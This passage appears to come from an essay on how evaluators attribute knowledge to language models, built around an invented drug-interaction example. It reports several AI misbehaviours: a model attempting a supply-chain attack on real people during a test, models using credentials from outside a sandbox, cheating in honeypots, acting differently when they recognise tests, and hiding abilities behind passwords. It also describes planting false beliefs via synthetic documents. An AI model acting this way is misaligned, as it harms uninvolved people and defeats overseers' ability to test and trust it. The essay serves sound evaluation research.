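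| Never right in many samples, but a probe that passes its control task ranks the answer first | The model has usable information about the answer | Whether the model itself ever uses it, and whether reading the proposed answer set off a derivation |
| Never right, and a probe finds nothing | No conclusion about storage | Whether another prompt, more thinking or a better probe would find it |

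## Testing whether the model uses the consequence unasked

Every test so far has asked the model about the interaction. A doctor who wants a discharge plan lists the patient's drugs, including A and B, without mentioning the interaction, and expects the plan to give the right doses. An evaluator who asks what happens when a patient on B starts taking A has already picked this pair out of all the pairs on the list, and that may be the step the model fails at.

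A model can also give the right answer when asked and then act against it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. Anthropic also found internal signs that Mythos 5 was aware of overstepping when it took reckless or destructive actions for a user. An evaluator who had only asked the model whom an attack would harm would have learned that it could tell, but would have predicted its behaviour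 wrongly.

### With and without a hint

Psychologists have a standard design for this problem. In studies from 1980 and 1983, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off mines under the roads, so he sends small groups along different roads to arrive together.

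About 10% of students found the solution without the story. After reading the story, about 30% did, and when the experimenters suggested that the story might help, the figure rose to about 75%. The suggestion contained nothing about rays or tumours. Many students therefore had what they needed and didn't think of using it. If we leave out the 10% who would have managed anyway, the share of the story's possible benefit that appeared without the hint was

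$$\frac{30-10}{75-10}\approx 0.31$$

The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead complained that schools fill children with "inert ideas". Educational psychologists now call knowledge inert when people can state it on request but don't apply it to a problem that calls for it. Gick and Holyoak found that students who first compared two stories with the same solution were more likely to use that solution, without a hint, on a problem about treating a tumour.

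### A task for the drug case

To copy this design, the evaluator needs a task in which the interaction changes the right result and the prompt doesn't mention it. She can ask for a discharge plan for a patient who has taken B for years and has just started A. A good plan lowers the dose of B or orders a blood test. In the control version, the patient has started drug C, which doesn't affect the enzyme, so B needs no change. She grades what the plan does about B, whether or not it gives a reason. A hinted version adds that the way the body clears these drugs may matter. With invented results:

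| Prompt | Plan adjusts B when the new drug is A | Plan adjusts B when the new drug is C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| Task with the hint | 85% | 15% | 70 points |

Let $u$ be the rate of adjustment without the hint and $h$ the rate with it. Then

$$\text{share used unasked} = \frac{u_A-u_C}{h_A-h_C} = \frac{15}{70}\approx 0.21$$

The same model might predict the interaction 95% of the time when asked about it, but a hospital that relied on this figure would greatly overestimate how good the model's plans would be.

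The share is informative only if the hinted difference is large. If the model does nothing about B even after the hint, it may not know what to do about a raised level of B, or it may be bad at writing plans. The evaluator then has to fix the task before she can learn anything about unasked use.

Small details in a task can prompt the model for the consequence. A form with a box for "interactions" is a hint, and so is a patient record that lists only drugs A and B, because the model has no other pair to consider. A list of eight or ten drugs is closer to what a hospital would send. The original car wash question also tested whether the model would use a consequence unasked, since it never mentioned that the car has to be there.

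### Planting a fact to see where it turns up

With real drugs, a good plan doesn't show whether the model used the interaction. The training text may have included plans for patients on A and B with the lower dose already in them, and the model may have copied the pattern. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by planting a false fact in a model. In ordinary text about bakeries, cakes bake at around 350 °F. If a model that has learned the false figure of 450 °F designs its bakery around the higher temperature, it can't have memorised that design from ordinary text.

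Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used planted facts to measure belief depth, by which they mean how far a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They planted 24 false facts, normally one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were invented news, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. Others were technical errors that sound plausible, and a few were absurd, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The researchers compared three methods:

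- **Prompting:** they stated the fact in a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and used the most convincing of 20 versions.
- **Mechanistic editing:** they directly altered the parameters associated with the fact.
- **Synthetic document finetuning:** they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treat the fact as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

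They then gave the models tasks that were less and less directly related to the fact. For the cake example, a model had to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for commercial bakeries, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Baking temperature affects that spending only through how long ovens last. Another model graded whether each answer agreed better with the false fact or the true one.

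Prompting and document training both passed this test for all but the absurd facts, while mechanistic editing failed. Document training's success is more impressive because the tasks looked nothing like the documents. Some effects extended to loosely related questions. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

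An evaluator copying this experiment should consider that a few consequences may have been in the training text. The documents were generated from a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true, and that description included some of the fact's implications. The researchers can at least search the documents for these consequences, which outsiders can't do with a commercial model's training data.

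The grading also left out answers that didn't reveal which fact the model was using. Suppose 30 of 100 answers follow the planted false fact, 10 follow the true one and 60 involve neither. The score is 30 out of 40, or 75%, although the model used the planted fact in only 30% of its answers. Leaving out the other 60 is reasonable for comparing two rival beliefs, but in the drug case the plans that ignore the interaction are the failures the evaluator is looking for, so she must count them.

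Finally, a model can use a fact too much. Models trained without the web pages and a marker at the start of each generated document tended to bring up the planted fact when answering unrelated questions. A model that mentions the enzyme in every discharge plan would do well on patients who take A and badly on those who take C.

### Whether the fact survives scrutiny

Prompting and document training gave similar results in the distant tasks but clearly different ones when the models were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that contained the planted fact, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while models trained on documents usually kept it, again except for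 the absurd facts, and often argued back with supporting details from the invented background.

The researchers planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason, and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. They tried four ways of lengthening the thinking, and none consistently weakened the false beliefs. In one case, the model recalled that 350 °F is the common advice for cakes and still settled on 450 °F. The model rarely changed a conclusion it had reached early in its thinking.

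The model with the false inverse-cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This is the reverse of inert knowledge, because the model relied on something it rejected on inspection. An evaluator who only asked for the criticism would have concluded that the planted law had no influence on the model.

Slocum and colleagues also checked whether the planted facts resembled ordinary knowledge inside the model. They trained probes on general knowledge to distinguish true statements from false ones. The probes classified most facts planted by prompting or document training as true, and the facts these replaced as false. In a stricter test, they planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained new probes to find any difference between the two sets. These probes detected most of the false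 facts, but missed all the document-trained ones about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

A model may still believe a fact that a probe can pick out. For example, the generated documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text, and a probe may have detected traces of that style. Passing a probe doesn't prove belief either, since the prompted facts passed the general-knowledge probes but the model abandoned them when challenged. Of the three kinds of test, the distant tasks are closest to what a doctor would see in a discharge plan, and the challenges best predict what happens when a patient objects.

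### False facts in the prompt

A model that uses a fact from its prompt may be going along with it without believing it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to distinguish this from belief by checking whether the model says where the fact came from. In one of their examples, the prompt states that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and the user wants an itinerary for Canada's capital that takes account of climate and altitude. A model that plans for thin air in New York has used the fact. If it also says in its answer or thinking that it relied on "the provided facts", the reply doesn't count towards the paper's "belief rate".

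By this measure, the untrained model, Qwen3-8B, had a belief rate of only 0.09 on simple questions about the facts. When it followed a false fact, it almost always cited the prompt as its source. In a separate comparison on 80 facts, it followed the false fact in 30% of its replies, but only 8% of its replies did so without citing the prompt.

The researchers then trained the model on documents about many different false facts, putting each document's fact in a marked part of the prompt. They tested it on facts that were not in the training data. The belief rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after 10,000. The trained model came close to models trained on a single fact when answering questions about what follows from that fact and making rough estimates that depend on it, except when the fact was an invented event dated after its original training data. It still cited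 the prompt much more often than those models in practical tasks such as debugging code, and it gave in more easily when the user pushed back.

Sutradhar and Roger raised the belief rate further by rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt. They acknowledge that this may have taught it not to mention its source without making it believe anything. To check, they used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates a model's activations into related words. When the untrained model processed a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in its middle layers. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely as for true facts. This is evidence that the model had stopped treating the fact as false, although the lens detects only certain words and could miss doubt in another form.

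The drug evaluator doesn't need to penalise a plan for citing its reasons. A plan that lowers the dose "because A blocks the enzyme that clears B" is better than one that lowers it without explanation. But she must keep the premises out of the prompt, because a model that uses premises it was given may only be following instructions.

### Whether a model knows it is being tested

Evaluators have measured test awareness by asking the model, counting what it says unasked, and looking for changes in its behaviour or activations. These methods often give conflicting results.

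In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models about a thousand prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked the models how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which is the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. The human comparison scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5.

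The result shows only that the model recognizes tests when asked, and the score depends only on the order of the ratings. A model that rated every test 90% likely to be a test, and every real conversation 80% likely, would get a perfect score of 1 and still call everything a test. Models that are asked outright often label ordinary requests as tests. If an evaluator asks "Was this a test?" only after tests and reports that the model said yes 90% of the time, the question itself may have prompted many of those answers. Asking it after real conversations too would show how often the model says yes when there was no test. An open question, such as what the user wanted from the exchange, is less leading, though it may still make a model suspicious.

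Counting unasked remarks avoids the leading question but misses much of what a model recognises. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, recognised most tests but hardly ever mentioned them. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open-weight models made almost no remarks about being tested in scenarios that tempted them to misbehave. Even in capable models, the remarks disappeared when the system prompt no longer told the model to reflect on its own thinking. So the count partly measures whether the prompt encourages such remarks.

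The count can also rise because the model's style changes. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a page of notes on Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, and less to any large change in how the model reasons about tests. A remark may also be an excuse. In the replications of the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid.

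Behaviour can reveal recognition that a model never puts into words. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained two models to use more type hints (notes in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds) in test-like settings than in realistic ones. They then resampled the models' reasoning until they could detect no remark about being tested. The difference in type hints between the two settings was still 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in the other. Probes trained on tasks other than coding could also separate the settings, with scores of 0.81 and 0.71 on the scale that Needham and colleagues used. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the experiment shows that silent recognition can guide behaviour, but not that it commonly does.

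Internal signals are harder to interpret than they look from such numbers. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried four methods from Anthropic's reports on Claude, each a way of adjusting a model's activations, on another model, Kimi-K2.5. Only one worked on Kimi-K2.5, and it changed how harmful the model was as well as how aware it was of being tested. A signal that seems to mean "this is a test" may partly mean something else, such as "this is fiction".

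Changes in behaviour have a similar problem, because a model that recognises a test can behave better or worse. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model's reasoning about being tested made it act covertly less often. A year later, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it read a scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. An evaluator who averages over both kinds of scenario might find no change, even though the model responded to the test in each.

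| Method | What a positive result shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ask afterwards | The model can recognise a test once someone suggests it | The question puts the idea into the conversation |
| Count unasked remarks | The model thought of the possibility by itself | Silence may be a habit, and a remark may be a stock phrase or an excuse |
| Compare behaviour in tests and real use | Something about the test changes what the model does | The two settings may differ in other ways, and opposite effects can cancel out |
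| Look for internal signals | The model has information that distinguishes tests | The signal may stand for something else, or have no effect |

### The figures for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. They share an underlying model, so results for one are evidence about the other. Anthropic's own assessment counted both suspicion the model voiced and internal signals. Help Net Security reports the first, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes the second from the model's system card. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) added results from a pre-release version. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) looked at behaviour.

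| Source | Result | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | More often than any other recent Claude model | The model voices suspicion that it is in a test |
| cheema | 43% of audit transcripts | Internal signals connect test awareness to a concrete choice |
| AISI | 96% of cases | The model considers that it might be in an alignment evaluation |
| peralice | Cheating falls from 34% to 7% | Behaviour changes when the prompt mentions a benchmark |

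The 43% and the 96% are compatible because they were measured by different criteria. For Anthropic's internal measure, an investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. Only scores of 6 or more count, and a transcript gets these only if the awareness affects something the model does. A model could recognise every test and still score low if it did nothing differently. Earlier models had lower shares (36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5). As cheema objects, the share doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

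AISI's criterion is much weaker, since a model can consider a possibility and dismiss it. The 96% is strong evidence of unasked recognition if the thought came up in the model's own reasoning, and weaker evidence if a question prompted it. The figure also needs to be compared with real use, because a model that suspects a test in 96% of tests and 90% of ordinary conversations is mostly showing general suspicion rather than recognizing tests. More broadly, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

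The experiment by peralice is close to Gick and Holyoak's. Fable 5.2 worked in a honeypot, an environment built to tempt it into cheating, with or without an opening line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. If the model had already been acting on the knowledge that it was being tested in every run, the line would have changed nothing. The 27-point drop in cheating suggests that it wasn't acting on that knowledge in at least a quarter of the runs. Fable 5.1 dropped only from 57% to 53%. It may have already recognised the test, or knowing about the test may not have affected its behaviour.

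The line could also have worked as a warning to behave, whatever the model thought about tests. A matched control prompt, such as a line calling the environment part of a developer toolkit, would help rule out the effect of adding any sentence. A line saying that someone will review the work would help test whether the original line acted as a warning. peralice spent only a couple of days on the research and calls it tentative. peralice also dropped the post's original title, which described the model as paranoid, after becoming less sure that the description was true.

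Still, the result affects how to read Anthropic's other tests. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to contain the model, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The newest model may be better behaved or better at noticing such scenarios, and is probably both. Anthropic accepts that the models' suspicion makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

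### When silence is evidence

A reasonable objection to all tests of unasked use is that a model may know about the interaction but leave it out of a plan because the plan is short or the effect seems too small to matter. A pharmacist, similarly, doesn't tell every patient everything she knows. In such cases, the evaluator would be wrong to report ignorance.

She can reduce the problem by choosing tasks that the model will get wrong if it leaves out the consequence. A summary of the patient's medicines can reasonably omit the interaction, but a plan that has to state a dose for B must take it into account. Even then, a model that gives the usual dose may know about the interaction and consider that dose acceptable.

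A better control is to include in the same task a consequence that the model certainly knows and that matters about as much. For example, aspirin raises the risk of bleeding in patients who take the blood thinner warfarin, and any current model can state this. If the model's plans address the interaction between warfarin and aspirin in 90% of cases and the one between A and B in 25%, a general habit of brevity can't explain the difference. If they address each interaction in 25% of cases, the evaluator has learned very little about what the model knows, because the result may only reflect how it writes plans. Pharmacists should confirm beforehand that the two interactions are about equally important, since otherwise the model may have been right to treat them differently.

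The same control works for test awareness. The evaluator tells the model plainly that it is in a test and counts how often it mentions this in its reasoning. Suppose a model mentions the test in 4% of cases when she has told it and in 3% when she hasn't. If it mentions a test equally readily however it learned of it, then

$$\text{share of tests recognised} \approx \frac{\text{mentions when not told}}{\text{mentions when told}} = \frac{3\%}{4\%} = 75\%$$

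If it had mentioned the test in 60% of the cases where she told it, the same 3% would suggest that it recognised only about one test in 20. The assumption is doubtful, because a model has little reason to repeat what the user has just said and more reason to comment on something it has worked out. The estimate of 75% may therefore be too high. But the calculation shows that a model can remark on tests equally rarely whether it recognises most of them or hardly any.

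If we ask the model for everything that might require a change of dose and it mentions the interaction, we cannot tell whether it had been withholding the interaction or whether the request started a search it would not otherwise have made. Asking afterwards why the plan left B unchanged is worse, because the question implies that the plan should have changed it.

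## Writing the attribution in a report

The evaluator now has to reduce hundreds of replies to a sentence or two that someone else will act on. It helps to consider first what that reader will do with them.

If the claim is about a hazard, the evaluator reports the most that a realistic user could get the model to state, and describes that user. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious users differ in their skill with elicitation techniques, their expertise in writing prompts and judging replies, and their computing power. If the claim is about reliability, the evaluator reports what the model does with the prompts and settings people will use, including in tasks where nobody asks about the consequence.

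A claim that the model lacks the information is harder to support, because a model can fail for many other reasons. *The Elicitation Game* tests elicitation techniques on models trained to hide an ability until they receive a password. It notes that people have sometimes drawn hidden abilities out of models long after release. Because a claim of absence depends partly on how thoroughly the evaluators searched, readers need to know how long they worked, what they tried and whether the model's safeguards were off.

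### What existing guidance requires

Most published guidance covers how to run tests rather than how to word the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is among the newest, and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Under this guidance, how hard evaluators should try to bring out an ability depends on the test's purpose, and they need not always aim for the upper limit. It suggests reporting average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk. Evaluators should also record every change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect. The guidance does not cover interpreting results or testing how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which includes testing whether it uses a consequence without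 being asked.

The International Network calls choosing a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the questions to choose the prompt and keep 20–30% for the final test. An evaluator with only one drug interaction can divide her wordings instead of her questions. She should probably reverse the proportions and keep most of the wordings for the final test, since a result from a handful of them is very imprecise. The guidance allows for this, because it treats the absolute number of questions as more important than the percentages.

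In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on the same subject, for comment until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has a section on analysing and reporting results, which the International Network's document lacks. The network's July document still links to this first draft. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on research into how reliable AI agents are, which matters for any claim about ordinary use.

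Guidance differs on how much help a model may have. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lets evaluators correct easily fixable failures during the test. Under its guidelines, a missing fact is easy to fix if one piece of text, added to every prompt, would supply it. If the fact is specific to one task, its absence is a real limitation. A standing instruction to check how the body clears each drug would therefore be a fair correction, but naming the enzyme for drug B would not. METR's *autonomy evals guide* labels its material version 0.1 and warns that the method can underestimate a model, or overestimate it if evaluators wrongly dismiss a failure as easy to fix.

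The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models uses a different test. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, commits companies that sign the code to matching both the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model and the conditions in which the companies expect it to be used. If those people include a pharmacologist, the evaluator should name the enzyme in the prompt, because she would think of it herself. The code's approach suits a claim about hazard better, because an attacker may have a hint that would be unfair to give when testing the model.

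The most detailed document on disclosure is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological hazards, developed in consultation with 23 experts. For full marks, a report must describe how the evaluators designed their prompts, with examples if possible, and state the limits on thinking, the sampling settings, the number of runs and a margin of error. It must also include results under other test conditions or explain their absence. The standard grades only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test could still get full marks.

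McCaslin and colleagues give sample wording for an invented model that scored 47.3% on average and 68.8% in its best run. They conclude that it can sometimes give expert-level answers, "though not reliably", which rightly separates the best result from the typical one. But the best run also used a prompt with a more academic tone, which is a different elicitation condition, so an evaluator should repeat that prompt before attributing the difference to chance. In another sample, extra software around the model raises the score to 52.6%, and then a higher resource limit and taking the best of five attempts raise it to 63.7%. Because the last step combines two changes, a reader can't tell which of them helped.

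The EU code also requires scores across different test settings, along with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Companies send these to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Five samples show a reader what the replies look like, but they are too few to estimate how often something happens. If a model acts on a consequence in 12% of its replies, five random replies will include no example 53% of the time.

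### The full table for the drug case

All the figures in this table are invented. The evaluator collected 200 replies under each condition, with thinking off except in rows marked otherwise. Drug C doesn't affect the enzyme that clears B, so every warning about it is false.

| Elicitation condition | Predicts the interaction between A and B | Falsely warns about C and B |
|---|---|---|
| Care plan that doesn't mention the interaction | 24 of 200 (12%) | not tested |
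| Open question | 70 of 200 (35%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Open question, thinking on | 150 of 200 (75%) | not tested |
| Open question with a matched filler | 76 of 200 (38%) | not tested |
| Open question with the enzyme named | 184 of 200 (92%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |

This is an access table with rates instead of yes-or-no entries. In the first row, a plan counts as a success if it lowers the dose of B or orders a blood test.

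Measured against the filler, the hint gain is

$$\text{hint gain} = 92\% - 38\% = 54 \text{ points}$$

The improvement over the open question alone is 57 points. The other 3 points also appeared with the filler, and a difference of six replies in 200 could easily be chance.

To see how much of each result comes from general caution, she subtracts the false warnings:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{open question:}\quad & 35 - 20 = 15 \text{ points} \\
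\text{enzyme named:}\quad & 92 - 15 = 77 \text{ points}
\end{aligned}
$$

General caution could therefore account for 40 of the 70 correct warnings on the open question, so most of the 35% figure may reflect caution rather than a weak grasp of the interaction. With the enzyme named, caution could account for 30 of the 184 correct warnings, or about one in six.

The subtraction is a little harsh, because a model that recognises the interaction might have warned out of caution anyway, and those replies get subtracted too. Suppose the model recognises the interaction at a rate $r$, and when it doesn't, it warns at the same rate $c$ as for drug C. If $w$ is the share of warnings about A, then

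$$w = r + (1-r)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{w-c}{1-c}$$

This gives a recognition rate of about 19% for the open question and 91% with the enzyme named. These rates differ slightly from simple subtraction for the open question and more with the enzyme named, but the verdict is the same under both methods.

Naming the enzyme reduced false warnings by 5 points compared with the open question, so extra caution is a poor explanation for the gain from the hint. The table doesn't quite rule it out, because nobody tested the filler on drug C. If the filler had cut false warnings to 5%, naming the enzyme would have raised them by 10 points relative to the filler, and caution might explain up to 10 points of the 54-point gain.

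The other empty cells matter more. Thinking raised correct warnings from 35% to 75%, but it may also have made the model warn about drug C more often. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with other models and tasks. Until the evaluator tests drug C with thinking on, she can't say how much of the improvement is recognition. The care plans have the same gap, since some of the 24 successful plans may have ordered a blood test for everyone.

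She also needs margins of error. If each row comes from ten wordings with 20 replies each, and wordings differ as much as in the earlier example, the margin on the 35% is about 25 percentage points. For the hint gain, she should test the same ten wordings with the filler and with the enzyme's name, calculate the gain for each wording, and report how much the ten gains vary.

### Wording each kind of claim

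For a reader worried about misuse, the evaluator might write:

> With thinking on, the model predicted in 75% of 200 replies to an open question that A raises the level of B. With thinking off, it made this prediction in 92% of replies when the prompt named the enzyme that clears B, and in 38% when the prompt instead contained a neutral sentence of the same length. A user may therefore get this answer without knowing about the enzyme. We did not test whether thinking also increases false warnings.

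The result with thinking comes first, although it is lower than the result with the hint, because anyone can turn thinking on but only some users would think of the enzyme. If an evaluator reported only the 92% with the hint, the model would seem dangerous mainly in expert hands.

If the premises concerned a toxin, a malicious reader would learn from this paragraph what to put in the prompt. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that evaluators leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party, and include a statement from that party in the report. The writer can still state in the public version that the prompt contained one technical term, and describe the training a person would need to think of it.

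For a hospital, the attribution should begin with the care plans:

> The model lowered the dose of B or ordered a blood test in 12% of 200 care plans for patients taking A and B. When a user asked whether the combination needed attention, the model warned of the interaction in 35% of replies. It also warned of an interaction in 20% of replies about drug C, which does not interact with B. Thinking was off in all these tests. Doctors and patients should not rely on the model to catch this interaction.

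If the hospital's software leaves the model's thinking mode on, this paragraph describes the wrong product. The evaluator can replace the result for direct questions with the 75% figure, but she would have to rerun the care plans. Those results may not improve by the same amount, because in a care plan the model first has to notice the pair of drugs.

The table can't support a claim of absence, since the model predicted the interaction under every condition. Suppose a second invented model never predicted it in any row. The evaluator might then write:

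> The model never predicted the interaction in 200 replies under each of five conditions, including one that named the enzyme and one with thinking on. Two evaluators spent 20 working days trying other prompts with safeguards off, but did not train the model further. We found no way to obtain this answer. A single prompt that reliably produces it would overturn this finding.

The EU code gives 20 working days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations of this kind. The last sentence follows McCaslin and colleagues, who want reports to state what evidence would prove a conclusion wrong and whether the evaluators decided this in advance.

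An evaluator who sees 200 failures in a row can write that she didn't obtain the answer, but not that a determined user couldn't. If the replies are independent, the success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, another person who made 200 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Claims that a model lacks an ability also become outdated. Under the EU code, companies update their reports when a model gains tools or more computing power for its answers, and when better test methods cast serious doubt on the old results. METR had a related difficulty during its short period of access to OpenAI's o1. Small changes to the software around the model kept improving the results, and METR declined to give a confident upper limit on the model's abilities. An evaluator in that position should report the best result so far and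 add that results were still improving when the work stopped.

### Published statements about what models know

*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines how a test result gains weight when a developer uses it to make a claim about ability or remaining risk in a system card, the report published with a model. Some findings about Anthropic's 2026 models illustrate what a reader can lose when this happens.

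The system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 reports a figure of 43%, which counts only test awareness that affected a choice. Shortening this to "the model knew it was being tested 43% of the time" would therefore be wrong. The figure also doesn't show the direction of the effect or how often the same signals appear in ordinary conversations. A fuller sentence would read: "In 43% of audit transcripts, reviewers found internal signs that the model had recognised a test and that this had affected a choice."

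Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos 5 was aware of overstepping. A reader could easily take this to mean that the model would have admitted it if asked, but asking is a different elicitation condition. It would also help to know how often the same signs appear when the model stays within its instructions. If they appear nearly as often, they may reflect the subject of the task rather than the model's judgement about it.

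The system card for the 5.1 models handles a similar problem better, because it attributes the useful answers about a harmful agent to queries by Anthropic's science fellows. But the fellows' success can't show how much help someone with the basic technical background specified in Anthropic's threshold would get from the models. Measuring that would require testing undergraduates, or restricting the prompts to those an undergraduate might write.

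### What to include, and common faults

A complete attribution won't fit into one sentence. The sentence itself needs the condition, the rate and the most important comparison. The rest can go directly below it:

- which version of the model the evaluators tested, when, and with which safeguards active
- what counted as stating the consequence (in the drug case, "take care with this combination" shouldn't count as predicting that the level of B rises)
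- the full elicitation condition, including thinking, tools and earlier conversation
- who could realistically bring that condition about
- how many wordings and replies there were, how many replies were correct, and the margin of error
- the results with a matched filler, and in cases where the consequence doesn't hold
- whether the evaluators chose the prompt on the same cases that they report
- which conditions matter to the reader but remain untested
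- for a claim of absence, the methods tried and the time spent

Most bad attributions omit one of these. The examples below use the invented drug results and assume that the ten wordings of the open question gave 19, 16, 14, 10, 5, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 correct replies out of 20.

| Fault | Faulty attribution | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| No condition named | The model knows that A raises the level of B. | When the prompt named the enzyme, the model predicted that A raises the level of B in 92% of replies. |
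| Best attempt reported as typical | The model predicts the interaction in 95% of replies. | The model predicted the interaction in 35% of replies across ten wordings, and in 95% with the most successful wording. |
| One wording | The model never warns about the combination. | Two of ten wordings produced no warning in 40 replies. The other eight produced 70 warnings in 160. |
| No control | Naming the enzyme raises correct warnings from 35% to 92%. | Naming the enzyme produced correct warnings in 92% of replies, compared with 38% for a filler of the same length. False warnings about drug C were at 15%, compared with 20% for the open question alone. |
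| Failure reported as ignorance | The model does not know about the interaction. | The model acted on the interaction in 12% of care plans, although it predicted it in 92% of replies when the prompt named the enzyme. |

The faulty sentence about 95% and the one about never warning could come from the same set of replies. Two evaluators who each tried a single wording could each publish one of them in good faith and seem to contradict each other.

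### Whether to write "knows" at all

None of the suggested attributions contains the word "knows". Some people would remove the word from evaluation reports and describe only performance. They can cite AI researcher Murray Shanahan's remark that a bare-bones language model "does not really know anything" because all it does is predict sequences.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that his concern is when certain words are appropriate, and that he never meant to reduce chatbots to mere predictors. He finds it reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in a bare model. He finds "belief" more troublesome, because the word originally applies to creatures that act, find things out and change what they do as a result. A simple chatbot can't, for example, go and check whether a pot is full of water. Shanahan still finds it natural to tell a colleague that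 ChatGPT "knows you're a computer scientist", since the literal alternative is a clumsy sentence about weights and strings of text. He thinks less caution is needed as systems gain vision, tools and bodies.

A current model with a search tool could look up drugs A and B, discover the interaction and correct its plan, which is close to the behaviour Shanahan has in mind. Removing the tool for a closed-book test gives the evaluator a better measure of stored information, but words like "believes" then fit the system less well.

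The best argument for dropping "knows" is that readers will make their own assumptions about when the model states the consequence. A doctor who reads that a model knows about an interaction will expect it to mention the interaction when it matters, as a competent colleague would. The drug model mentions it in 12% of care plans. "Predicted the interaction in 92% of replies when the prompt named the enzyme" is longer but much harder to misread.

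However, a report of performance alone doesn't give readers what they need either. It describes 200 replies the evaluator has already collected, while the hospital wants to know how the model will reply to new prompts. A useful report has to go beyond its data and attribute some lasting property to the model. Avoiding the word "knows" only makes this attribution implicit, because readers will still take the 92% as a prediction.

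The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin give an account of capabilities in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Roughly, a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. They put "tried" in quotation marks and give it a technical meaning because their account doesn't require a model to have intentions.

On this account, the care plans are poor evidence that the drug model lacks the capability. A model writing a care plan may not be checking for interactions at all, so missing them there doesn't show that it would miss them if it checked. The same applies to the password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game*. To show that a model lacks a capability, an evaluator needs evidence that it was attempting the task.

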